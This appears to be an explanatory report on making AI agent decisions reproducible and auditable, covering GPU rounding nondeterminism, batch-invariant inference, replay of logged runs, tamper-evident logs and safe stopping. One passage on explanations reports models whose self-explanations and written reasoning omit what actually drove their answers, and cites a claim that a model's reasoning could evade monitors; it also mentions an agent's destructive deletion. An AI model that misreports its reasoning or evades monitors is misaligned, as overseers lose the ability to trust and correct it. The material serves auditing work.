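Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of eight numbers that produce 102 different totals depending on the order in which they are added.

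A model's scores come from very long sums, which a GPU divides among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that answers mostly don't vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, though that is a common explanation. It repeated the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

The order of addition changes because servers process many users' requests together and divide up the sums differently depending on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request is alone, the GPU keeps two cores busy by having one add a and b while the other adds c and d, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four requests, each core can take whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

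The refund agent's scores may therefore differ slightly between a busy Saturday and three in the morning. This does not mean that other customers' data leaks into the calculation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the batch size and the text of the other requests, and found that the text never made a difference.

### From a rounding error to a different decision

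A tiny change in the scores changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. At that rate, a 200-token answer would have about a 32% chance of at least one changed token, if the changes were independent.

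The number format also affects how many tokens change. In a separate comparison, the same model had 320 changed tokens with bfloat16 (a common format that keeps few digits), 45 with float16, and none with the more precise float32. But float32 needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

Tests can easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model gave identical scores for 512-token inputs at every batch size they tried, but different scores for 384-token inputs in batches of 8 and 16. If the shop tested claims of only one length, it might wrongly conclude that its agent's answers were repeatable.

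Once one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because the model bases each new token on the text so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but rarely for more than a few after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern when it gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight continued with "New York City".

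Both of those answers are correct, and most changes in wording are probably as harmless. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the conclusion changes by giving a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The load changed the text on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, or 2.5%. The model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. If refund decisions were equally sensitive, server load could affect about 25 of the 1,000 decisions the agent makes each hour, and the shop's error rate might not change.

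### Making the sums independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to make the model's calculations batch-invariant, so that a request's result does not depend on which other requests are in its batch. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. The company changed the three kinds that add up many numbers:

- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers inside the model. Usually each core handles one request, but in small batches the software splits a request's sum among idle cores. The new kernel never splits the sum and leaves some cores idle. This costs little because small batches finish quickly anyway.
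- **Matrix multiplication** does most of the model's work. Standard software picks a different method for each size of batch. The new kernel uses one method for every size and is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.
- **Attention** combines information from earlier tokens. It was the hardest to change, because the order of addition also depends on how many of those tokens the server has already processed and stored. The new kernel stores new tokens before it starts, so that it treats old and new ones alike. It also divides the work into pieces of a fixed size. With 1,000 tokens, standard software might use four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number in the next. The new kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

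With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines for running models, now offer similar modes. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version is still in beta, and it makes answers repeatable at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed as well as at zero. SGLang's mode is less dependable with seeds. Xin and colleagues found that its seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

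### Faster alternatives

A batch-invariant mode slows down every request, including those that don't need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang, one of which needed a repeatable answer, switching on the deterministic mode cut total output from 931 tokens a second to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, lets users mark the requests that need repeatable answers. It first generates a few dozen tokens normally, then recalculates them in a pass of fixed size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. If a token differs, the system keeps the matching tokens before it, replaces it with the recalculated one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Users see only tokens that have passed the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

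The shop could mark only the requests in which its agent decides whether to give a refund, not those in which it just chats with customers. But it would have to mark them in advance, because it would be too late once a customer disputes a decision.

LLM-42 works less well when many requests need it. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 18% to 45% of the tokens it generated, depending on the model. It discarded the most with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. This may be because a rounding error can change which parts process a token. The prototype also pauses all requests during each check and can't reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

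Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels produce the same result for a request wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each new prompt alone and then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. With 32 real requests, CoRun took 32.6 milliseconds to generate one token for each, compared with 19.4 for ordinary vLLM and 88.4 for vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

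This design suits large jobs such as running a benchmark. It would be wasteful for the shop at night, when a few claims would share a batch with about 250 dummies. Processing prompts one at a time also causes delays. When 256 requests arrived at once, no answer got past its first token for 30 seconds.

Xin and colleagues released the newest of these systems, Detent, in November 2026. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and much of the variation comes from the engine switching between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few settings that control this switching and fixes them at values that run fast on the operator's typical traffic. Its median time per token was 1% to 22% longer than the ordinary engines'. If the traffic changes, the settings may no longer suit it. In the worst case, the engine took more than four times as long as with the right settings.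 Changing the settings can also change the answers.

### Other sources of variation

Besides batching requests differently, a server may read a long prompt in one piece or several, and it may reuse stored work from an earlier request or calculate it again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole engine. With the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state of the random number generator, any two runs must produce exactly the same scores at every position that both reach.

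They tested the special modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also matched every time with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading a text and generating it. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines had mismatches in every kind of test. One cause was an attention kernel that chose its method using a text-length limit for the whole batch. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, so these results don't show how often users would get different answers.

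The team's own engine, Vosti, has computer-checked proofs in two parts. The first shows that scheduling and stored work never change what the engine gives each kernel to calculate. The second shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

This is the strongest guarantee of the four systems, but the proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. They would not cover a compiler fault like the one that affected Claude in 2025. Vosti also runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models.

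### Why the overhead figures disagree

Published costs of determinism range from almost nothing to a tenfold slowdown. Part of the confusion is over units. The increase from 26 to 42 seconds in Thinking Machines Lab's test is 62% more time, but it is also a 38% loss of throughput, the amount of work done per second. The table converts the main results to time relative to the same engine's ordinary mode:

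| System | Test | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 1,000 short answers | 1.6 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues, large jobs | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues, several loads | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues, one generation step | 4.6 |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues, several loads | 2.8 to 10.3 |
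| LLM-42 | One request in 11 deterministic | 1.02 |
| CoRun | One generation step | 1.7 |
| Detent | Several loads | 1.0 to 1.2 |

The highest slowdown figures come from tests in which requests keep arriving. An engine that can't keep up builds a queue, and the waiting time counts as part of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues report that the gaps between Detent and the two engines' special modes were largest in runs where the queue never stopped growing. An operator could avoid much of this waiting by paying for more servers.

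Speedups also depend on the baseline. Vosti generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. CoRun's claimed throughput gain of 15% to 324% is also relative to vLLM's mode.

Baselines also improve. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 was 33% faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on one set of conversations when 10% of requests needed repeatable answers. Xin and colleagues later found that this mode ran 1.76 times as fast on a newer version of SGLang. Their results on the same conversations imply that LLM-42 is now about 15% slower than SGLang's mode. Xin and colleagues had an interest in this result because they developed a competing system, but they checked that their copy of LLM-42 ran about as fast as the original.

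Detent's figures currently look best, though they come only from its developers. LLM-42 might still suit an operator who needs repeatable answers for only a few requests.

### What has to match to repeat a result

An auditor may want to repeat a result from an engine that has none of these features. Cankaya shows that this is possible on NVIDIA GPUs without slowing the engine down, if the operator records the right conditions:

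| Condition | Must it match? |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Yes, though some closely related models, such as the H100 and H200, gave identical results |
| Model weights and their quantisation (the compressed number format) | Yes |
| Software versions | Yes, though some minor updates changed nothing |
| Number of GPUs that share each calculation (tensor parallelism) | Yes |
| Batch size at each step | Yes, unless the kernels are batch-invariant |
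| Individual GPU | No |
| Number of GPUs that the model's layers are spread over (pipeline parallelism) | No |
| Minor firmware version | No |
| Text of other requests in the batch | No |

Batch size is the only condition on the list that changes constantly, and the operator can record it as one number per step. If the engine reads some prompts while it generates answers to others, the operator also has to record which requests were at which stage and how long each request was.

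Cankaya found one exception, in a few kernels for models compressed to whole numbers. These kernels let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the results vary even when every condition matches. The common explanation about unpredictable cores is correct for these kernels. One affected model became repeatable when Cankaya switched to a different kernel.

The shop can't record most of these conditions because its supplier runs the servers. Even if the supplier recorded them, it might have replaced the GPUs or software by the time a customer disputes a refund months later. The shop should therefore save the agent's original output in its event log rather than rely on generating it again.

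### What a repeatable answer does not guarantee

Determinism doesn't make a model more accurate. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that gave every token a score of zero would be perfectly deterministic. On the mathematics problems that Xin and colleagues used, accuracy with Detent and with SGLang's deterministic mode was within about half a percentage point of the ordinary engine's. If a deterministic refund agent accepts a forged courier notice once, it will accept the same notice every time.

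Determinism also applies only to identical requests. If a customer adds "please" to a claim, the model receives different input and may decide differently, as some agents did when Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased the agents' instructions. The harness can also change the input by accident. If it includes the current time, no two requests are identical, and the shop would have to use the original time when it reruns a claim.

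A fixed answer can also hide a close decision. Suppose the model's scores make "approve" 51% likely and "refuse" 49%. At a temperature of zero on a deterministic engine, the agent approves the claim every time, so the decision looks certain. If the shop ran the claim ten times at a temperature of 1, recording the seed for each run, it would probably get a mixture of decisions and could send the claim to its staff. The shop could still repeat any of those runs by reusing the recorded seed.

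## Keeping the records needed to reconstruct a decision

On 20 December the refund agent pays $120 for a lamp that the customer bought 45 days earlier. In March an auditor flags the payment, because the shop's policy page allows refunds for only 30 days. To find out whether the agent made a mistake, the shop has to reproduce the decision, which can mean four different things:

| Aim | Question it answers | What it needs |
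|---|---|---|
| Recompute the output | Did this model really produce this text? | The same input, model, type of hardware, software versions and batch sizes |
| Replay the run | What happened at each step? | The saved result of every model and tool call |
| Estimate the odds | Would the agent usually decide this way? | The same model and inputs, and many repeated runs |
| Explain the decision | What made the agent pay? | Repeated runs with and without a change to one input |

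Recomputing is useful mainly when someone doubts the record. Cankaya proposes it as a way to check what untrusted operators claim to have run, because the rounding errors in a model's output identify the model, software and hardware that produced it. A match would support the shop's claim that the named model produced the text in its log, but would not show whether the payment was correct.

Staff could estimate the odds by giving the agent the December claim 20 times. If it pays in only three runs, its true rate of paying is probably between 3% and 38%. That would make the payment unusual, but staff would need more runs to learn how unusual.

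### The record for one refund

The auditor would need at least these items from 20 December:

| Item | In this case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions and settings | Exact version names and the full text of the instructions | The auditor tests the current agent and blames the old one for its behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | The policy page as the agent received it | The auditor judges the payment by a later policy |
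| Tool calls and results | The order lookup returned 5 November | A wrong lookup looks the same as a misread date |
| Random seed | The seed, and how many random numbers the run had already used | A repeated run takes a different course |
| Permissions checked | The $200 cap and the date rule, with their results | Nobody can tell whether a check failed or never ran |
| Human approvals | Who approved, when, and what their screen displayed | The shop blames a reviewer for missing something they never saw |
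| Side effects | The payment service's confirmation and the email to the customer | The shop knows what the agent decided but not what it did |

Suppose that in December the policy page included a paragraph extending the limit to 60 days for holiday purchases, and staff removed it in January. If the log contains only a link to the page, the auditor will read the March version and conclude that the agent broke the policy. Staff may then change how the agent behaves, even though it was right. A saved copy of the December page would quickly show that the agent followed the policy.

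Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so an investigator who doesn't have the retrieved text may find nothing wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured what missing records cost. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable. An AI investigator then tried to find that step:

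| Records available | Correct step | Correct component |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30% | 66% |
| No record of what each agent received | 19% | 56% |
| Also no record of the system's configuration | 17% | 54% |

Logs that keep only an agent's outputs are therefore much less useful. But even with complete records, investigators found the right step less than a third of the time, and being able to rerun parts of the system raised this only to 33%. The investigators used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The experts also disagreed fairly often before settling on final labels, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible.

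### Replaying a run from its records

Record-and-replay makes a past run repeatable without making the model deterministic. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a version for agents:

1. A developer marks the boundaries in the agent's code, meaning the places where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next.
2. During the live run, the software saves the input and output each time the agent crosses a boundary, and numbers them in order.
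3. For a replay, the agent's code runs again, but each boundary returns its saved output. No model runs and no money moves.
4. If the code calls a boundary more or fewer times than it did originally, the replay stops with an error.

The method can also test a repair. In one of the paper's incidents, an agent used an order number as the refund amount, and the repair was a cap in the payment tool. To test it, Chronicle returns the model's original bad request from the record but actually runs the new payment tool. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. If the tool's output also came from the record, the test would fail with either tool, because the new code would never run.

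Chawla and Koul introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools for six such incidents, and the tests detected 51. Most of the undetected errors made no difference to the recorded case, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. One recording tests a repair against only one input, so the shop would still need to try other amounts. The six agents were tiny and used simulated models. A boundary that reads something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database, may not replay faithfully. A live test of a payment tool should use a dummy account.

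Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested replay with real models in *Repair or Resample?*, using 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Their software, SymTrace, restarts the system and checks each request against the original. If they match, it returns the recorded result, and if they differ, it stops. At a chosen point, it lets the system continue live. Rerunning a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, even with the model's temperature at zero, and SymTrace raised this to 81%. Some differences are to be expected, since everything after the chosen point can still vary.

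### Replays that only look faithful

A replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 situations in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot five times and had a fixed program, instead of a model, continue from it. The five replays always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 situations when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

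The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence. All five copies restarted the sequence at the same wrong place, so comparing them with each other could not reveal the error. Once the researchers saved the position, every restored run matched the original. The shop should likewise compare a replay with the original log rather than with a second replay.

Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and required the printed outputs, database changes and test results all to match the originals. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched, and the number rose to 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step.

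Most of the 29 mismatches were harmless. In 25 of them, the replay stopped because a login token's expiry text differed, and 24 of these reached the right database state when allowed to continue. The other four were more worrying because their outputs and test results matched but their databases differed. At the shop, a replay might send the customer the correct message but record a different refund in the accounts, so staff should compare both the messages and the accounts.

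### Changing one input and running again

A faithful replay shows what happened but not why. To find out why, the shop can use counterfactual replay, in which it changes one input and lets the agent decide again. Suppose the agent pays in 19 of 20 runs with the December policy page, but in only one of 20 when staff delete the holiday paragraph and change nothing else. In that case, the paragraph raised the chance of payment by about 90 percentage points, which is good evidence that it drove the decision.

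The unchanged runs are essential, because an agent may decide differently on a second try for no particular reason. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this control into a test set in a simulated online shop, where the traps include an outdated policy document. An AI investigator studies a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent finish five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

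*success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action*

In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. When investigators replaced the email with a correct one, most of them got five successes out of five, compared with one for the placebo, a score of +80 points. Another investigator changed a refund amount in the step just before the email, which made the outcome worse, with no successes compared with three for the placebo.

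Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at +51 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. No model succeeded on five of the failures. Restarting from a random step without correcting anything succeeded 28% of the time, so an engineer who credits the repair whenever a rerun succeeds will often be wrong. Luan and colleagues found a smaller effect in their harder tasks, where plain reruns succeeded on at most 7% of failures in three attempts, while a single change aimed at the suspected fault succeeded on 20%.

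A correction that fixes the outcome doesn't prove what originally caused the error. If the agent misread a date early on, correcting the final payment may fix the outcome but leave the misreading in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that removing an error can leave its effects behind. If a false note about a customer also led the agent to put a hold on their account, deleting only the note leaves a hold that would never have existed without it. The investigator would have to restore the account to its state before the note.

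Few researchers meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had AI models classify 41 papers on agent failures and found at most three that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent. In most studies, a person or a model reads the transcript and names a cause. This takes much less work, but the person or model can easily mistake something that merely accompanied a failure for its cause.

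### The agent's own explanation

If asked why it paid, the agent generates new text from the conversation and the question, and this text may have little to do with how it made the decision. The "confession" in the title of Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion is text of this kind, as is the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested models' explanations of their own answers when the real cause was known. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three models for which the paper gives the figure, the added sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth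 in 6.4%. Tests of the models' internal workings did not settle whether they still used the expert's opinion when writing the explanation. That question matters little to an auditor, because the explanations almost always omitted the cause either way.

An agent's apology is no better as evidence, because an apologetic agent may be just as likely to repeat the mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing, revealed the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, the models blamed the text or the setup only four times. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

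Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence because it exists before the decision and can influence it, but it also leaves things out. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier tests in which, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a range of 40% to 90% across 12 open models. These results vary too much for the shop to rely on any one figure when deciding how far to trust its own agent.

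*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result for agents. The study gave 15 open models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to have written down its decision to do so if the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed a related gap in seven models but widened it in four.

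The refund agent gets nearly all its information, apart from the claim itself, through tools, so its written reasoning may not mention the stored note or policy paragraph that determined its decision. The shop may also lack the full reasoning, since many suppliers return only a summary.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence that the model could evade such monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that reading the reasoning can expose far more misbehaviour than checking actions and outputs alone.

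It makes sense to save the reasoning and treat it as a lead. If the holiday paragraph appears in it, the auditor can use a counterfactual replay to test whether that paragraph affected the decision. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons and their confidence, while separate control software records their actions. If the two records differ on what the agent did, an investigator should rely on the record of actions.

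### Protecting and storing the records

The harness should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. People can also alter logs, so the shop can use a hash chain to make changes detectable. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the December payment from $120 to $20, the entry's hash no longer matches its contents. An insider could hide this by recalculating that hash and every later one, so the shop should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was false when the harness wrote it.

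These records are cheap to store. Chronicle added 23 millionths of a second and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, though its test agents handled very little text. If each refund took ten calls of 80 kilobytes, the shop's 720,000 monthly refunds would fill 576 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, each month's records would cost about $13 a month to keep. Customers' photographs could need more space than all the text. The shop can save space by storing each version of the policy page once and having each decision's record refer to it by its hash.

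Privacy is a harder constraint, because a complete record includes names, addresses and whatever customers wrote. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it saves anything. That protects customers, but no later run can test the agent's decision if it depended on a detail Chronicle removed. Limits on access can also slow an inquiry, as Anthropic found in 2025.

Customers in the EU can also ask a company to erase their data, although the General Data Protection Regulation makes exceptions for records that the law requires or that legal claims depend on. Erasing an entry would break a hash chain. To avoid this, the shop can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a customer's key then makes their details unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but the shop's lawyers would need to agree that this counts as erasure.

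The supplier may also retire the model before an inquiry ends. Replay from records still works because it doesn't call any model, and Liu and Lu used it on runs that a 2024 version of GPT-4o had produced. But the shop could no longer estimate how often the old model would have paid, or test what had influenced it, because a newer model might decide differently. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give customers the right to run them.

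The shop should therefore run these tests on disputed decisions as soon as a supplier announces that it will retire a model. If the model is open-weight, the shop can keep a copy. Canale and Soulis drew two-thirds of the failures they studied from open-weight models, partly to keep the runs reproducible.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aviation has long required equipment used only for keeping records. International standards require flight data recorders to keep at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. The recorder has its own protected housing, so it can survive a crash that destroys the aircraft. The shop can do the equivalent by keeping the log in a separate account, as it does with its backups.

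Even good recording equipment can lose evidence if it doesn't keep records long enough. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time. Records of disputed refunds can be lost in the same way, because the agent keeps working and nobody knows for months which records will matter.

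Automated cars keep a narrower record. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. These entries are meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving. They don't show why the system braked, just as the shop's approval log would show who authorised a payment but not why the agent proposed it.

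### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside them. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

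These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

For most systems, Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs but doesn't list what they must contain. A company could plausibly comply without saving the text of every document its system retrieved, and then be unable to settle a dispute like the one over the lamp. Keeping logs for six months would be enough for the auditor's question in March but not for a lawsuit the following winter. The shop should base its own retention period on how long customers have to challenge a decision.

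The US state laws require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, they must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A mistaken refund would not qualify under either law. Three days is very little time to reconstruct what an agent did, especially if another company holds part of the log.

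## Choosing a safe state

When the shop's agent is making bad payments, somebody has to stop it and decide what condition to leave the refund service in. A safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without unacceptable harm. "Off" is a safe state for a table saw but not for an aircraft in flight, because shutting the aircraft down could kill everyone on board.

A fail-safe design puts a system into its safe state when something breaks. Many trains use air pressure to hold their brakes off, so a burst pipe applies the brakes. Fail-safe design works only if the system can always reach a safe state directly. An aircraft landing automatically in fog has no such state a few metres above the runway, so its autopilot needs to be fail-operational, meaning it can complete the landing despite a failure. That requires duplicate equipment, but a common-cause failure can disable all the duplicates.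 With graceful degradation, a system keeps its most important functions and drops others, as when a car with an engine fault limits its speed but still gets the driver home.

The refund service, like the saw, is generally safe to stop, since customers can usually wait an hour for their money. An agent halfway through repairing a live database may be unsafe to stop, like the aircraft.

### How machines stop

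IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of the company's robots. The refund agent has rough equivalents:

| Category | What the machine does | Rough equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | The shop cuts off the agent in the middle of a payment |
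| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The harness completes or cancels the current payment, then the agent loses its credentials |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | The agent pauses but keeps its credentials |

Cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous than a controlled stop. Control Design, a trade magazine, gives the example of a mill that rolls metal sheet under high tension. A controlled stop can reduce the tension gradually, whereas a sudden loss of power leaves the sheet taut and liable to break. In a fire, however, the magazine recommends a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, because people need to get out at once.

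ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, has allowed only categories 0 and 1 since its first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996). In a category 2 stop the motors keep their power, so a fault in the controls could start them again. Universal Robots uses category 1 for the red emergency button on its robots. It uses category 2 when a sensor detects someone nearby, and the robot may then resume automatically. The shop could likewise pause its agent when the order database is slow, but if an attacker may be controlling the agent, the shop should revoke its credentials.

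Under the same standard, an emergency stop must not create additional hazards, so some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a workpiece in place. Resetting the stop must not restart the machine, so someone has to give a separate command. The standard also treats an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so a pause button would not justify removing the shop's payment cap. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British version of a later edition, does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

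### The Cruise crash

Engineers call the safe state of an automated car a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane, where other vehicles may hit it, or by pulling over, which requires it to keep moving for a while.

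On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over while she was pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived.

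Pulling over makes sense after a light knock to the side, because clearing the lane reduces the risk of a second crash. But it is safe only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit. In this case, the first stop was safer than the manoeuvre that followed. Under a better rule, the car would stay still after any serious or unclear collision until a person had checked around and underneath it. This would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is far less harmful than dragging someone.

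A separate dispute arose because Cruise, in early communications with some regulators, said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had dragged her. Cruise later released a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators at the briefings on 3 October. Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but they had not pointed it out aloud. Fox Business reports in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* that GM shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations after the crash.

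### The Waymo power cut

The Cruise car should have stopped and asked a person for help. Two years later in the same city, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped to ask for help at the same time and blocked traffic.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

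Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. They failed in this one because a single cause made many cars send requests at the same time. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. They can keep up if 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, but if each car sends two, the backlog grows by 800 requests an hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour then waits 40 minutes.

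Waymo doesn't give its staffing levels or waiting times, and its account doesn't mention the cellular networks, which failed during the outage according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Extra staff could not have helped any cars that lost their connection.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking at the roadside was a much better safe state for the whole fleet than waiting at intersections. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles during an earthquake or a fire.

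Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, so someone might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the control system treats each car as independent. Under Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, robots inside buildings must not stop where they would block emergency exits, fire alarms or fire extinguishers.

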